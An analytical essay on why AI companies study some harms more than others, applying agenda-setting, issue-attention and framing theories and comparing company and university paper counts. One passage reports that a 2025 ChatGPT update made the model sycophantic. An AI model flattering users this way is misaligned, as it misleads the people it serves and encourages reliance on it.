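# Why some AI harms attract developer attention and others do not

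## How issues compete for limited attention

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, study and guard against some harms far more than others. Biological weapons get some of the most attention. The leading developers employ specialists to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and they have published capability thresholds that call for extra safeguards before release. The working conditions of data labellers are among the issues developers focus on least. Labellers, many of them contractors in poorer countries, rate a model's answers and tag violent or sexual text so that the model learns not to produce it. The safety documents that accompany a new model rarely mention labellers' pay or how the work affects them.

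Severity explains some, perhaps most, of the difference in how much attention developers give to AI harms. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, which a bad labelling contract could not do. But data labellers are already being harmed, while harm from an engineered pandemic is still mainly a forecast. Scholars who studied poverty, crime and pollution also found decades ago that the attention a problem gets is only loosely related to its severity. They developed their theories to explain publics and governments, so the theories need some adjustment to apply to a company.

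Developer attention means the papers, tests, framework categories, staff, computing power and product changes that an AI company devotes to a harm. A framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tracks and what it will do about them. Anyone can count papers or read a framework, but companies rarely disclose how many people or chips work on a given harm. Adding a category to a framework takes a few paragraphs, whereas computing power used for safety tests is unavailable for the company's next product. A harm can therefore be prominent in policy documents yet receive little staff time or computing power.

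### Competition for a place

An agenda is the list of issues that a group is seriously dealing with at a given time, and it is short because attention is limited. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in several arenas, such as the news media, legislatures and courts. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", because a newspaper has only so many columns and a committee only so many days for hearings. A problem's place on the agenda therefore depends on its rivals as well as its own seriousness, and keeping that place takes sustained drama. The arenas also reinforce one another, as when a hearing generates news coverage that leads to another hearing.

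This competition distributes attention very unequally. Geels and Penna (2015), who used the model to study car safety, summarised the result as a hierarchy in which a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them under discussion, and most stay on the margins.

A company's safety team is an arena of this kind, with a fixed number of researchers and a few weeks of testing before each launch. If the model holds there, a new harm should push out an older one even when the older one has not improved, and harms with a vivid worst case should hold attention longer than slow or scattered ones. Maratea found in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* that blogs made room for more public problems, but the old principles of selection still applied online. By the same logic, a company that doubled its safety staff could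 end up doing twice as much work on the harms already on its list instead of taking up new ones.

News coverage may well determine how the public ranks competing issues. The classic evidence comes from Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 voters who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected political coverage from the nine outlets that supplied almost all of the town's campaign news (five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks). They sorted the answers and the coverage into 15 categories, and split the coverage into major and minor items by length and position. The correlation between the emphasis that the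 media and voters gave to the main issues was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together.

Those numbers are startling, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. The tables list only five main issues, and critics summarised in Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory* object that such broad categories inflate the coefficients. The correlation for major items also varied by outlet. It was .96 for the *New York Times* but only .30 for *Time* and for *Newsweek*. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that correlations do not prove an agenda-setting effect, though they did try to rule out other explanations. If voters mainly absorbed news about the candidate they leaned towards, their priorities should have matched that news best, but in 18 of 24 comparisons they matched the news as a whole more closely. Voters and editors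 were also unlikely to have been reacting separately to the same events, since few voters saw a campaign except through the media.

McCombs and Shaw borrowed their central distinction from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Researchers later studied how the press also tells people *how* to think about an issue, moving from the prominence of issues to the attributes that coverage gives them (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004).

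The prediction for AI harms is that people will name as serious whatever the news has recently covered, especially when they have no experience of their own to draw on. Montgomery College calls issues such as petrol prices "obtrusive" because people notice them without the news. A model that conceals its aims from its developer is unobtrusive, unlike a lost job, and nearly everyone who worries about one has read or heard about it somewhere. The Chapel Hill study is evidence about which issues the public names, not about which ones a company works on.

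### Surges, windows and ready-made solutions

Issues can also lose attention after they gain it. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm over American domestic problems follows a regular cycle more than it follows changes in real conditions. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, some experts are alarmed but the public is not, though conditions are usually worse then than when the public notices. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people become euphorically confident that society can soon solve the problem. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people. In the fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored, and as a newer issue enters its own second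 stage. In the last, which Downs called a twilight realm, the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

The final stage differs from the first because organisations and programmes created during the surge of attention remain. Downs gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up during the War on Poverty and which was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue. Downs was describing one issue without counting cases, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) counted changes in the organisation of the US federal government across many policy areas. They found cycles in most areas, with organisational activity highest either when public concern peaked or just afterwards.

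According to Downs, problems that go through the cycle have three features: a minority suffers from them much more than the majority does, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. Poor conditions in data labelling fit all three. There are far fewer workers than users, cheap labelling benefits both developers and customers, and the work is dull to look at. Any burst of concern should therefore fade, perhaps leaving a supplier code of conduct. Biological weapons fit badly, since a pandemic threatens almost everyone and is exciting in Downs's sense. However, Downs wrote about problems from which people were already suffering, and concern about a danger that has not yet struck may fade because few events renew it.

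Downs did not explain what decides whether a surge of alarm leads to action. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed that question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, statistics, complaints and focusing events (sudden, visible events such as a plane crash) turn a condition people tolerate into a problem they think somebody should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop and trade proposals, often for years and often before anyone has a problem for them to solve. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Occasionally the three streams join and a policy window opens briefly. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then attach their proposals to the problem of the moment. Knaggård's *Framing the Problem* (2013) adds that this joining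 depends on earlier work in the problem stream, because the way people have framed a problem determines which proposals can be attached to it.

Unlike the other accounts, Kingdon's predicts that among equally grave harms, the one with a usable remedy already available should get more attention. A developer that already knows how to write test questions or train a filter to block certain answers can do something about dangerous biology questions within months. Nobody has a comparable tool for the slow erosion of trust in news. A company with no hostility to the subject might therefore neglect a harm because it lacks a method for addressing it.

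### Issues that never come up for decision

Competition and cycles both concern issues that someone has already managed to raise. In the early 1960s, sociologists and political scientists disagreed about who held power in American towns. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) observed in *Two Faces of Power* that sociologists kept finding it concentrated while political scientists kept finding it widely spread. They argued that power has a second face, which researchers miss if they watch only open decisions. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called it nondecision-making, which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, its myths, and its institutions and procedures.

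A nondecision occurs when prevailing values, accepted rules and power relations keep a grievance from ever becoming a proposal. By contrast, an executive who reads a proposal on labellers' pay and turns it down has made a decision, even if nothing changes. Bachrach and Baratz took an example of a nondecision from a study of a small town known as Springdale. School administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals.

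Critics of AI companies can easily abuse this idea, because silence on a subject seems to confirm it. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but said that a researcher can observe a latent grievance and the rules and values that weigh against it. A critic applying this test to a developer needs evidence that some employees or contractors hold the grievance. The critic also needs evidence that something identifiable, such as a publication review or the criteria for promotion, discourages them from raising it, and a gap in a list of published papers doesn't show either.

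Their definition of power narrows the claim further, because it requires a conflict of values and compliance out of fear of a penalty. When someone complies because the request is reasonable by his own standards, they call it authority. A researcher who studies pathogens because she believes they are the gravest danger is not subject to power in this sense, even if her employer's revenue benefits from her choice. A colleague who would rather study labour conditions but drops the idea for fear of his next review is subject to it, even though the two publish the same papers.

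### Causes, culprits and remedies

Whether a harm seems like a company's responsibility depends a good deal on how people describe it. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though not every frame does all four. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, which picked out foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended support for the rebels' opponents.

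The same four steps give different results for the two AI harms. In the usual frame for biological weapons, the problem is that a would-be attacker gets expert help, the cause is a malicious user with a capable model, the judgement is undisputed, and the remedy is a better-guarded model. In the labellers' case, critics name low pay and distress as the problem, trace it to the way developers buy labour, call it exploitation and ask for different contracts. A machine-learning team can make a model better guarded, but changing contracts is the purchasing department's job.

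The information a frame omits can matter as much as the information it includes. Entman retells an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 lives for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent took the certain option. Only 22 per cent did when the same choice was described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of none. Both descriptions were accurate, but the first mentioned only lives saved and the second only deaths. A frame can also reinforce itself. Entman observed that in the debate before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions first. Hardly anyone heard the case for negotiation, so it won few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. The term "AI safety" could have the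 same effect if it came to cover only catastrophes and misuse, because people who raised concerns about wages or energy use would then seem to be discussing a different subject.

The political scientist Deborah Stone argues that people accept a bad condition as a public problem only once they trace it to human action that someone could change. She sorted the causal stories people tell into four kinds, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. In an accidental story, nobody is to blame, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly did the harm. In a mechanical story, the harm comes through an intermediary, such as a machine or an official who follows orders. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but cause damage that they did not foresee or did not bother to check for.

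Each story about a harm makes a different party responsible, so the parties fight over which one to tell. A story about a terrorist who misuses a model puts most of the blame outside the company and makes the company responsible only for preventing misuse. If a hiring tool marks down women, the developer can say the harm was inadvertent because the training data carried old prejudices, while a critic can say it was intentional because the company knew and shipped the tool anyway. Stone's scheme suggests that developers will most readily take up harms whose accepted story has an outside culprit or a technical fault. It also suggests that a harm developers would rather ignore gets their attention when someone proves the company knew about it, for instance with a leaked memo.

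### What carries over to a company

A company has no electorate, and its chief executive can change its priorities in an afternoon. It deliberates mostly in secret. It also hires people partly for what they already believe, while a government can't choose its public that way. Some parts of the theories therefore don't apply inside a company, especially Downs's bored mass public and Kingdon's elections. These affect a developer only from outside, if at all.

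The parts about organisations carry over better. Staff time is limited in a laboratory, as it is in a legislature. Teams outlast the concerns that led to their creation, and people look for problems that suit the methods they already have. Controlling what comes up for decision is, if anything, easier in a hierarchy. *bacharach and baratz two faces of power* (2007), a post on an organisational-theory blog, suggests that many American school superintendents work this way, taking safe issues to their boards and keeping other decisions for themselves, though this is only an impression.

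Penna and Geels (2014) apply these ideas to business more fully in *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)*, which describes five phases. In the first, activists raise a problem and firms ignore it or play it down. In the second, public concern grows, and firms unite behind an industry association and offer small improvements. In the third, policymakers start to investigate, and firms promise voluntary action and call radical solutions unfeasible, while some quietly explore them in their laboratories. In the fourth, substantive laws arrive and firms start to diversify. In the fifth, customers want something different and firms reorient in earnest. Corporate attention intensifies only in these last two phases, once the problem affects the economic environment. Geels and Penna doubt that a social problem will enter an industry's core mission unless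 addressing it also makes economic sense. By 2012, the carmakers had moved towards low-carbon technology slowly and without full commitment, because the pressure on them had weakened.

On this model, labellers are stuck in the first phase. They are scattered, they have little power over the firms that use their work, and customers cannot tell from a chatbot's answer how much the labellers earned. The model fits biological weapons less well. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first thresholds in 2023, before any law required it and with little sign that customers were asking for it. This could be the voluntary promise of the third phase, made to forestall regulation. Or the founders and staff may have believed in the danger, a source of attention that a model built on carmakers barely allows for.

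Penna and Geels found that car firms sometimes developed radical technology for political and social purposes. This blurred their initial distinction between symbolic responses, such as lobbying and public relations, and substantive ones, meaning new technology. An AI company's safety paper can likewise be both sound research and useful publicity, so counting papers will not separate the two.

### Neglected or skewed against what

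To call a harm neglected is to say that it gets less attention than it would under some standard, so the claim means little until someone states the standard. The same is true of skew, which is how far a company's safety research portfolio (the way it divides its research among harms and methods) departs from a baseline. In an invented example, a company devotes 20 of its 100 safety papers in a year to biological misuse, while university researchers devote 2 in every 100 of theirs. No recorded incident involves an AI-assisted biological weapon, and a panel of experts assigns that danger a quarter of all expected harm. It is then correct to say that the company's share is 18 percentage points above the universities' share, 20 above the share of recorded incidents, and 5 below the panel's estimate.

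Independent research is the easiest baseline to measure because the papers are public. (The next section gives counts of company and university papers.) It is an imperfect baseline because grants, fashions and available data shape what university researchers study. They often lack access to the internals of the most capable models, so they study what they can reach. Some also take company money. A gap between what company and university researchers study may also reflect a sensible division of labour, since a developer can run experiments on an unreleased model and a sociologist can interview data labellers.

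Documented harm is an appealing measure because it describes events in the world rather than researchers, but it favours harms that leave a record. Lists of AI incidents draw heavily on news reports, so they partly reflect what the media chooses to cover, and they miss harms that are diffuse, private or hard to trace to a model. Unless somebody adds weights, an incident count treats a wrongful arrest and an embarrassing chatbot reply as equal. The most serious problem here is that the count leaves out catastrophes that have not happened, and it falls when safeguards work.

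Experts and the public can both consider future dangers and compare harms as different as a death and an insult. But experts disagree widely about AI, so a survey's results depend on who counts as an expert. A panel of machine-learning researchers would rank harms differently from a panel of labour lawyers. The public's answers will partly reflect news coverage, if the Chapel Hill study is any guide, and they also depend on how questions are worded. Entman cites survey research on AIDS in which a majority backed patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Similarly, a survey question about AI's "risks to humanity" could produce a different baseline from one about "harms to people like you", even in the same population.

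## Which harms company and university researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of company and university research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers are by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). By the study's count, 1,178 of the papers are about safety and reliability.

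Their main result is that only 4 per cent of the companies' papers, and 6 per cent of the universities', touch on areas they consider high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. A less quoted result, in a footnote, is more favourable to the companies, which devote 16 per cent of their papers to safety, compared with 12 per cent for the universities. The two results are compatible because most company safety work is pre-deployment research, which examines a model before release, while the 4 per cent is an attempt to measure post-deployment research, which examines a model's effects once people use it.

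### From 9,439 papers to 4 per cent

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they also took papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of new models.

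Many AI papers have dozens of authors at several institutions, so each institution was credited with only its share of a paper, a method known as fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half of the paper and half of its citations. Counted this way, the companies have 1,527 papers, including 255 on safety, and the universities have 3,578, including 438 on safety.

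They identified the safety papers in two steps. First they kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a long list that included "bias", "risk", "testing" and "trust", which roughly halved the collection. Then they had an OpenAI model judge whether each remaining paper concerned safety and reliability, which removed about two-thirds of them. The model also put each paper into one of eight categories. Company work is concentrated in alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and in testing and evaluation, and output in both has grown quickly. But the definitions are broad. Alignment includes making a model functional and helpful, and testing includes ordinary performance benchmarks, so some of the companies' 16 per cent is work they would do to sell a better product even if they had no interest in safety.

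The 4 and 6 per cent come from a separate search. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, including those the model had not labelled as safety research, for words belonging to eight areas. They counted a paper under misinformation, for example, if its title or abstract mentioned misinformation, disinformation, spam or phishing. The search found 67 company papers and 217 university papers.

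The 67 papers are 4 per cent of everything the companies published on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety. The researchers themselves misread the result as a share of safety research in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a post summarising the work for their research group, the AI Disclosures Project. They wrote that 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before deployment.

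The paper also gives the percentage of papers in each area that count as safety research, which allows a fairer estimate. It ranges from 18 per cent in finance, where a paper may simply describe a model for analysts, to 94 per cent in copyright. If those percentages hold equally for companies and universities, roughly 32 of the companies' papers in the eight areas are safety papers, or about 12 per cent of their 255. The same calculation for the universities gives about 19 per cent. The companies' share is still lower, but it is three times the figure in the post.

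### Company and university rates, area by area

The totals don't show how much the areas vary. The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, so comparing raw counts would make the companies seem to neglect almost every area. Dividing an area's share of company papers by its share of university papers corrects for this, and a ratio of 1 means equal rates. On misinformation, the companies have 8 papers out of 1,527 (0.52 per cent) and the universities have 53 out of 3,578 (1.48 per cent). The ratio is 0.35, so the companies publish on misinformation at about a third of the university rate.

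| Area | Company papers | University papers | Company share | University share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 1.57% | 0.78% | 2.01 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 1.56 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 1.09 |
| Behavioural | 6 | 16 | 0.39% | 0.45% | 0.88 |
| Commercial | 5 | 16 | 0.33% | 0.45% | 0.73 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.59% | 1.01% | 0.59 |
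| Medical | 9 | 53 | 0.59% | 1.48% | 0.40 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.52% | 1.48% | 0.35 |

Company research focuses more on accuracy than university research does, and less on misinformation and medicine. Accuracy here covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), coding errors and factual errors, all of which annoy the customer using the product. Misinformation mostly harms people who read what the customer publishes, which makes it an externality, a harm to people other than the buyer and the seller. The contrast fits a commercial explanation, but there are other possible explanations, which have to be assessed separately from the counts.

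Companies nearly match universities in the behavioural row, a smaller gap than the headline suggests, though both rates are tiny. The row covers persuasion, sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with the user) and addictive design, harms that critics often accuse companies of ignoring.

These counts are too small to support more than a few conclusions. Four more company papers on misinformation would raise the company-to-university ratio for that area from 0.35 to 0.53. A rough calculation gives 95 per cent ranges of 0.2 to 0.7 for misinformation, 0.2 to 0.8 for medicine and 1.2 to 3.5 for accuracy. It treats the adjusted counts as whole papers and assumes they vary as counts of rare events do. The differences in these three areas are probably real, although their size is uncertain. In the other five areas the range includes 1, so it is unclear from these data whether companies or universities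 publish at the higher rate. The range for copyright, which has only five papers in total, is about 0.3 to 9.

Companies have published fewer medical and behavioural papers than universities, but those papers have more citations in total. The companies' 9 medical papers have 1,239 citations, compared with 880 for the universities' 53. Their 6 behavioural papers have 581, compared with 198 for the universities' 16. Across all eight areas, each group has a little over 5,000 citations. A few famous papers could account for most of the company total. Even so, other researchers tend to read what a large company publishes on these harms, so a company's choice of topic affects more than its own output.

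### Weak points in the count

A keyword search finds only papers that use its terms, and several of these lists are narrow. The medical list consists of hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so it would miss a paper on chatbots that give patients bad advice unless the abstract used one of those terms. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioural papers covers addiction or relationships with chatbots, but their list includes "addictive" and omits "companion", "attachment" and "emotional reliance". It also includes "reward-hacking", where a model exploits a flaw in its training objective to score well, which often has little to do with influencing users. Narrow lists lower the percentages for both companies and universities, so they distort the ratios less than the percentages, provided that both groups use the same vocabulary.

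The company papers also come mostly from Google DeepMind, which accounts for 969 of the 1,527. Microsoft has 369. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that people most associate with AI safety, together have 126, so the 4 per cent figure is weak evidence about them. Meta has only 64, partly because the researchers did not collect papers from its website.

The paper also has small inconsistencies. The medical count for universities is 53 in the table and 57 in the text, which would move the ratio only from 0.40 to 0.37. The text gives the gap between university and company papers on medicine and misinformation as "3 or 5 times", but the counts beside it give more than six. More seriously, Strauss and colleagues name three OpenAI models as the classifier in different places and report no comparison of its labels with human judgements. This makes the 16 and 12 per cent figures and the eight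 categories less reliable, but it doesn't affect the keyword counts.

Pre-deployment and post-deployment work also overlap. The researchers had two AI models examine the testing and evaluation papers, and the models classified 15 to 35 per cent of them as dealing substantively with post-deployment issues. A paper's category is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers products in use.

Counts of published papers miss research that companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues found that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind was holding research back for competitive reasons. OpenAI, for example, was studying a harm that barely appears in the published record. In the spring of 2025, after users complained that an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, the company wrote that it had research under way on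 "mirroring and emotional reliance" but had not yet made it part of its deployment process.

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a later journal version of the study. It uses the same 9,439 papers from the same period, and its abstract gives the same conclusions, with "risk and reliability" in place of "safety and reliability". Peer review is some reassurance, but the new version is not a second test of the finding and does not cover papers after March 2025.

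### Hundreds of firms, up to 2022

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) examines "responsible AI" research, meaning research on the ethical, social and legal side of the technology. It starts from 1,771 firms that hold at least one American AI patent and compares their peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 with those of 100 leading universities, almost 6 million papers in total.

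Of the 519 firms that had published AI research, 34.5 per cent had published at least one paper on responsible AI. That is about 179 firms, or a tenth of the original 1,771. Among the 100 firms and 100 universities with the most AI papers, the firms devoted a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than the universities did. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates comparable to those of elite universities.

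The two studies count different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that companies devote the larger share of their papers to safety. Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifier on papers from three conferences about ethics, fairness and accountability, so it identifies work resembling what those conferences accept. Alignment and model testing, which make up most of the safety research at the five large companies, may not qualify. They also applied the classifier only to peer-reviewed papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their work on their own websites. The studies suggest that large developers devote a larger share of their research than universities do to controlling and testing models, and that firms in general devote a smaller share to the wider social consequences.

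Conference papers show the same preference. Between 2018 and 2022, more than 250 firms had papers at each of ten leading general AI conferences, while the three responsible-AI conferences had papers from 33, 28 and 6 firms. The share of papers with a company author rose from 29 to 37 per cent at the general conferences and stayed between about 20 and 23 per cent at the responsible-AI conferences. Even so, half of the 50 most-cited papers from the responsible-AI conferences had an industry author, and Google contributed to ten of them.

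Company research was also narrower. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 391 responsible-AI papers written entirely by company researchers with 10,408 written entirely by academics. The company papers focused on bias, algorithmic fairness, explainable AI (methods for showing why a model gave an answer) and how people interact with AI. Academics wrote more about moral questions, human rights and the environment. Both groups wrote about privacy. The pattern held when the researchers compared the company papers with a random 400 of the academic papers, so the smaller number of company papers doesn't explain it. The pattern was specific to responsible AI, as companies and universities covered largely similar themes at the general conferences.

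Finally, Ahmed and colleagues used patents to see whether firms build on this research. American patents cited 88 company papers on responsible AI and 7,532 on conventional AI, but much of that gap probably reflects how few responsible-AI papers exist. For university papers the figures are 396 and 15,236, a ratio of 2.6 per cent, which is close to the 2.5 per cent they use as a reference line for the ratio of responsible to conventional AI papers. University work on responsible AI may therefore reach patents about as often as expected from its volume. The company ratio is lower, at 1.2 per cent, but companies also publish less of this research. Patents are an awkward measure because firms can use research without them. IBM released a toolkit for detecting bias as free, open-source software, and a firm can change its product rules without patenting anything.

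The classifier agreed with human checkers on 92.4 per cent of 500 random papers, and two other classification methods gave similar results. The study's greater limitation is that its data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most of the industry's current products existed.

### Harms that both groups mostly leave alone

Comparing companies with universities cannot reveal a harm that both neglect. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) checked whether both neglect chatbot addiction and deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability that people stop practising because a model does the task for them. They searched the documents that accompanied seven series of models (GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek) between 2022 and 2025, and the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences over the same years.

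Research on AI safety at those conferences grew from about 600 papers in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Out of roughly 18,000 papers on all subjects in 2025, 10 concerned cognitive or mental health, which is about one in 1,800, or one for every 200 safety papers. Over the four years they found no paper on deskilling and two on addiction. One of the two proposed a way for online services to suggest breaks to their users, and the other argued for regulating highly personalised AI as a kind of "digital heroin". In the company documents, too, these harms received much less attention than discrimination, violent or sexual content, malicious use and factual errors. (What such documents report is the subject of a later section.)

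The keywords probably make the neglect look somewhat worse than it is. The published list for addiction includes "over-reliance" and "dopamine" but not "sycophancy", though Chalkidis and Søgaard describe sycophancy as one of the causes of addiction. They did not check the conference results by hand, and they present them as trends, not exact totals. But even if they had missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true number would be 100 out of 18,000.

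A stronger objection is that people who study deskilling publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard review much of this work. A study in a medical journal found that endoscopists did worse without AI assistance after they had grown used to it. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Neither study appeared at the conferences in the count. Researchers have not ignored these harms, and at least one developer has helped to study them. But the engineers who train models read machine-learning conference papers far more than medical journals, so the work may reach them late.

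These counts can only find harms that fit their categories. Chalkidis and Søgaard left out environmental and socioeconomic harms, and neither they nor Strauss and colleagues counted papers on the pay and conditions of data labellers. Researchers may neglect labellers, but these two studies provide no evidence of it. Research on biological weapons is nearly as hard to trace, because Chalkidis and Søgaard group it with research on cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material under malicious use. That category came third among their areas at the conferences, well behind factual errors and discrimination. Biological weapons are prominent in company policy but do not seem to be in published research, perhaps because a detailed paper on them could itself be dangerous.

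### Have companies stopped studying bias?

The studies appear to disagree about how much attention companies give to bias. Strauss and colleagues write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". Chalkidis and Søgaard find that discrimination and hate speech are among the leading topics at conferences and were a primary concern in company documents throughout the period. Ahmed and colleagues put bias and fairness near the top of what companies study within responsible AI.

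Most of the conflict arises because the two groups counted different things. Chalkidis and Søgaard credit a company with considering a harm if its documents discuss it, test for it or state an intention to reduce it. A developer that runs a standard bias test on every new model and reports the score in a system card gets credit each time. Strauss and colleagues leave system cards out, so the same developer gets no credit unless it also publishes research. The conference papers do not resolve the conflict either, because Chalkidis and Søgaard did not separate company authors from university authors, and academics may have written most of the papers on bias.

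The two studies' findings may also differ because they cover different years and companies. Ahmed and colleagues' data end in 2022 and include IBM, a leading publisher on responsible AI that is not among the five companies in the other study. Both studies could be right if companies published a lot of research on bias until 2022 and less afterwards.

Even so, "only" is too strong. The chart of papers by institution leaves out any category in which an institution has fewer than ten papers, so a company with nine papers on bias looks the same as a company with none. Each paper also counts in only one category. A new test for racial bias in a hiring model might count as testing and evaluation, and a method for training the bias out might count as alignment. Companies specialise in both, so the one-category rule probably hides more bias research at companies than at universities.

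The most likely explanation is that large developers still routinely test their models for bias but publish less research on it than they used to, while academics continue to publish it. The evidence for routine testing is good, but the evidence for the decline is weaker because it depends on an unchecked classifier and small yearly counts. Sorting the recent conference papers on bias by their authors' employers would be a fairly easy way to test whether the decline is real.

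## Whether profit steers safety research

Compared with universities, the large AI companies publish more about errors that annoy their own customers and less about misinformation and medicine. The usual explanation is that a company studies what helps its product sell and avoids what might make the product look dangerous. Companies in other industries have certainly done this. It is harder to prove that AI companies do, because a company that cared only about profit could publish many of the same papers as one staffed by people sincerely worried about AI.

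### What a company gains and loses by studying a harm

Research on a harm can benefit a company by lowering the damages and fines it will have to pay, by keeping customers who would otherwise leave, and by improving the product. But research costs money, and it may produce a finding that plaintiffs, regulators or journalists can use against the company. A simple formula for V, the value of the research to the company, is:

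V = r(L + K) + B − qX − C

L is the legal cost the company expects if it does nothing about the harm, and K is the revenue it expects to lose as customers leave. The research lets the company avoid a fraction r of both. B is the extra revenue from a better product. X is the cost to the company if a damaging finding reaches the public or a court, q is the chance of that, and C is the cost of the research.

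The figures below are purely illustrative, and dollar amounts are in millions. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms the user.

| Term | Hallucination | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| r, fraction of the cost avoided | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L, legal cost | 10 | 20 |
| K, lost customers | 100 | 10 |
| B, better product | 40 | −10 |
| q, chance of a damaging finding | 0.1 | 0.4 |
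| X, cost of that finding | 10 | 50 |
| C, cost of the research | 15 | 15 |
| **V, value to the company** | **57** | **−36** |

Developers have a clear commercial reason to study hallucination. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a precedent may cancel the subscription, and a more accurate model sells better, so the research would be profitable even if nobody sued. But users who depend on a chatbot are the least likely to cancel. Curing their dependence would probably make them use the product less, which makes B negative, and a finding that the product makes lonely people lonelier would help anyone suing the company.

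Now suppose that emotional dependence also costs users and their families $400 million, none of which reaches the company through lawsuits or cancelled subscriptions. Research that removed 30 per cent of this cost would be worth $120 million to them, more than three times what the company would lose. A company that considers only its own profit will still not do the research, because the cost to users and their families is an externality.

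Lawsuits can make safety research more or less profitable because they affect both sides of the formula. If L rose to $150 million and nothing else changed, research on dependence would be barely profitable, with V at $3 million. But a company that has studied a harm can no longer claim ignorance of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that courts may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its product could be unsafe. If L and X rise by the same amount, research becomes more attractive only when r is larger than q. In the example r is smaller, so a $100 million rise in both would lower V from −$36 million to −$46 million. Liability encourages research most reliably when courts also punish companies for failing to investigate harms.

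Publishing is a separate decision. A company can study a harm, fix what it finds and keep quiet. This gains it most of the benefit and lowers q, though not to zero, because courts can order a company to hand over its files.

### Harms for which nobody sends the company a bill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, argues in its discussion of market failures that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Each of these conditions lowers L. A million people who lose $100 each may never sue. If a company expects to pay $100 million in damages ten years from now, the cost today is about $39 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If there is also only a one-in-ten chance that a court will trace the harm to that company, the expected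 cost today falls below $4 million.

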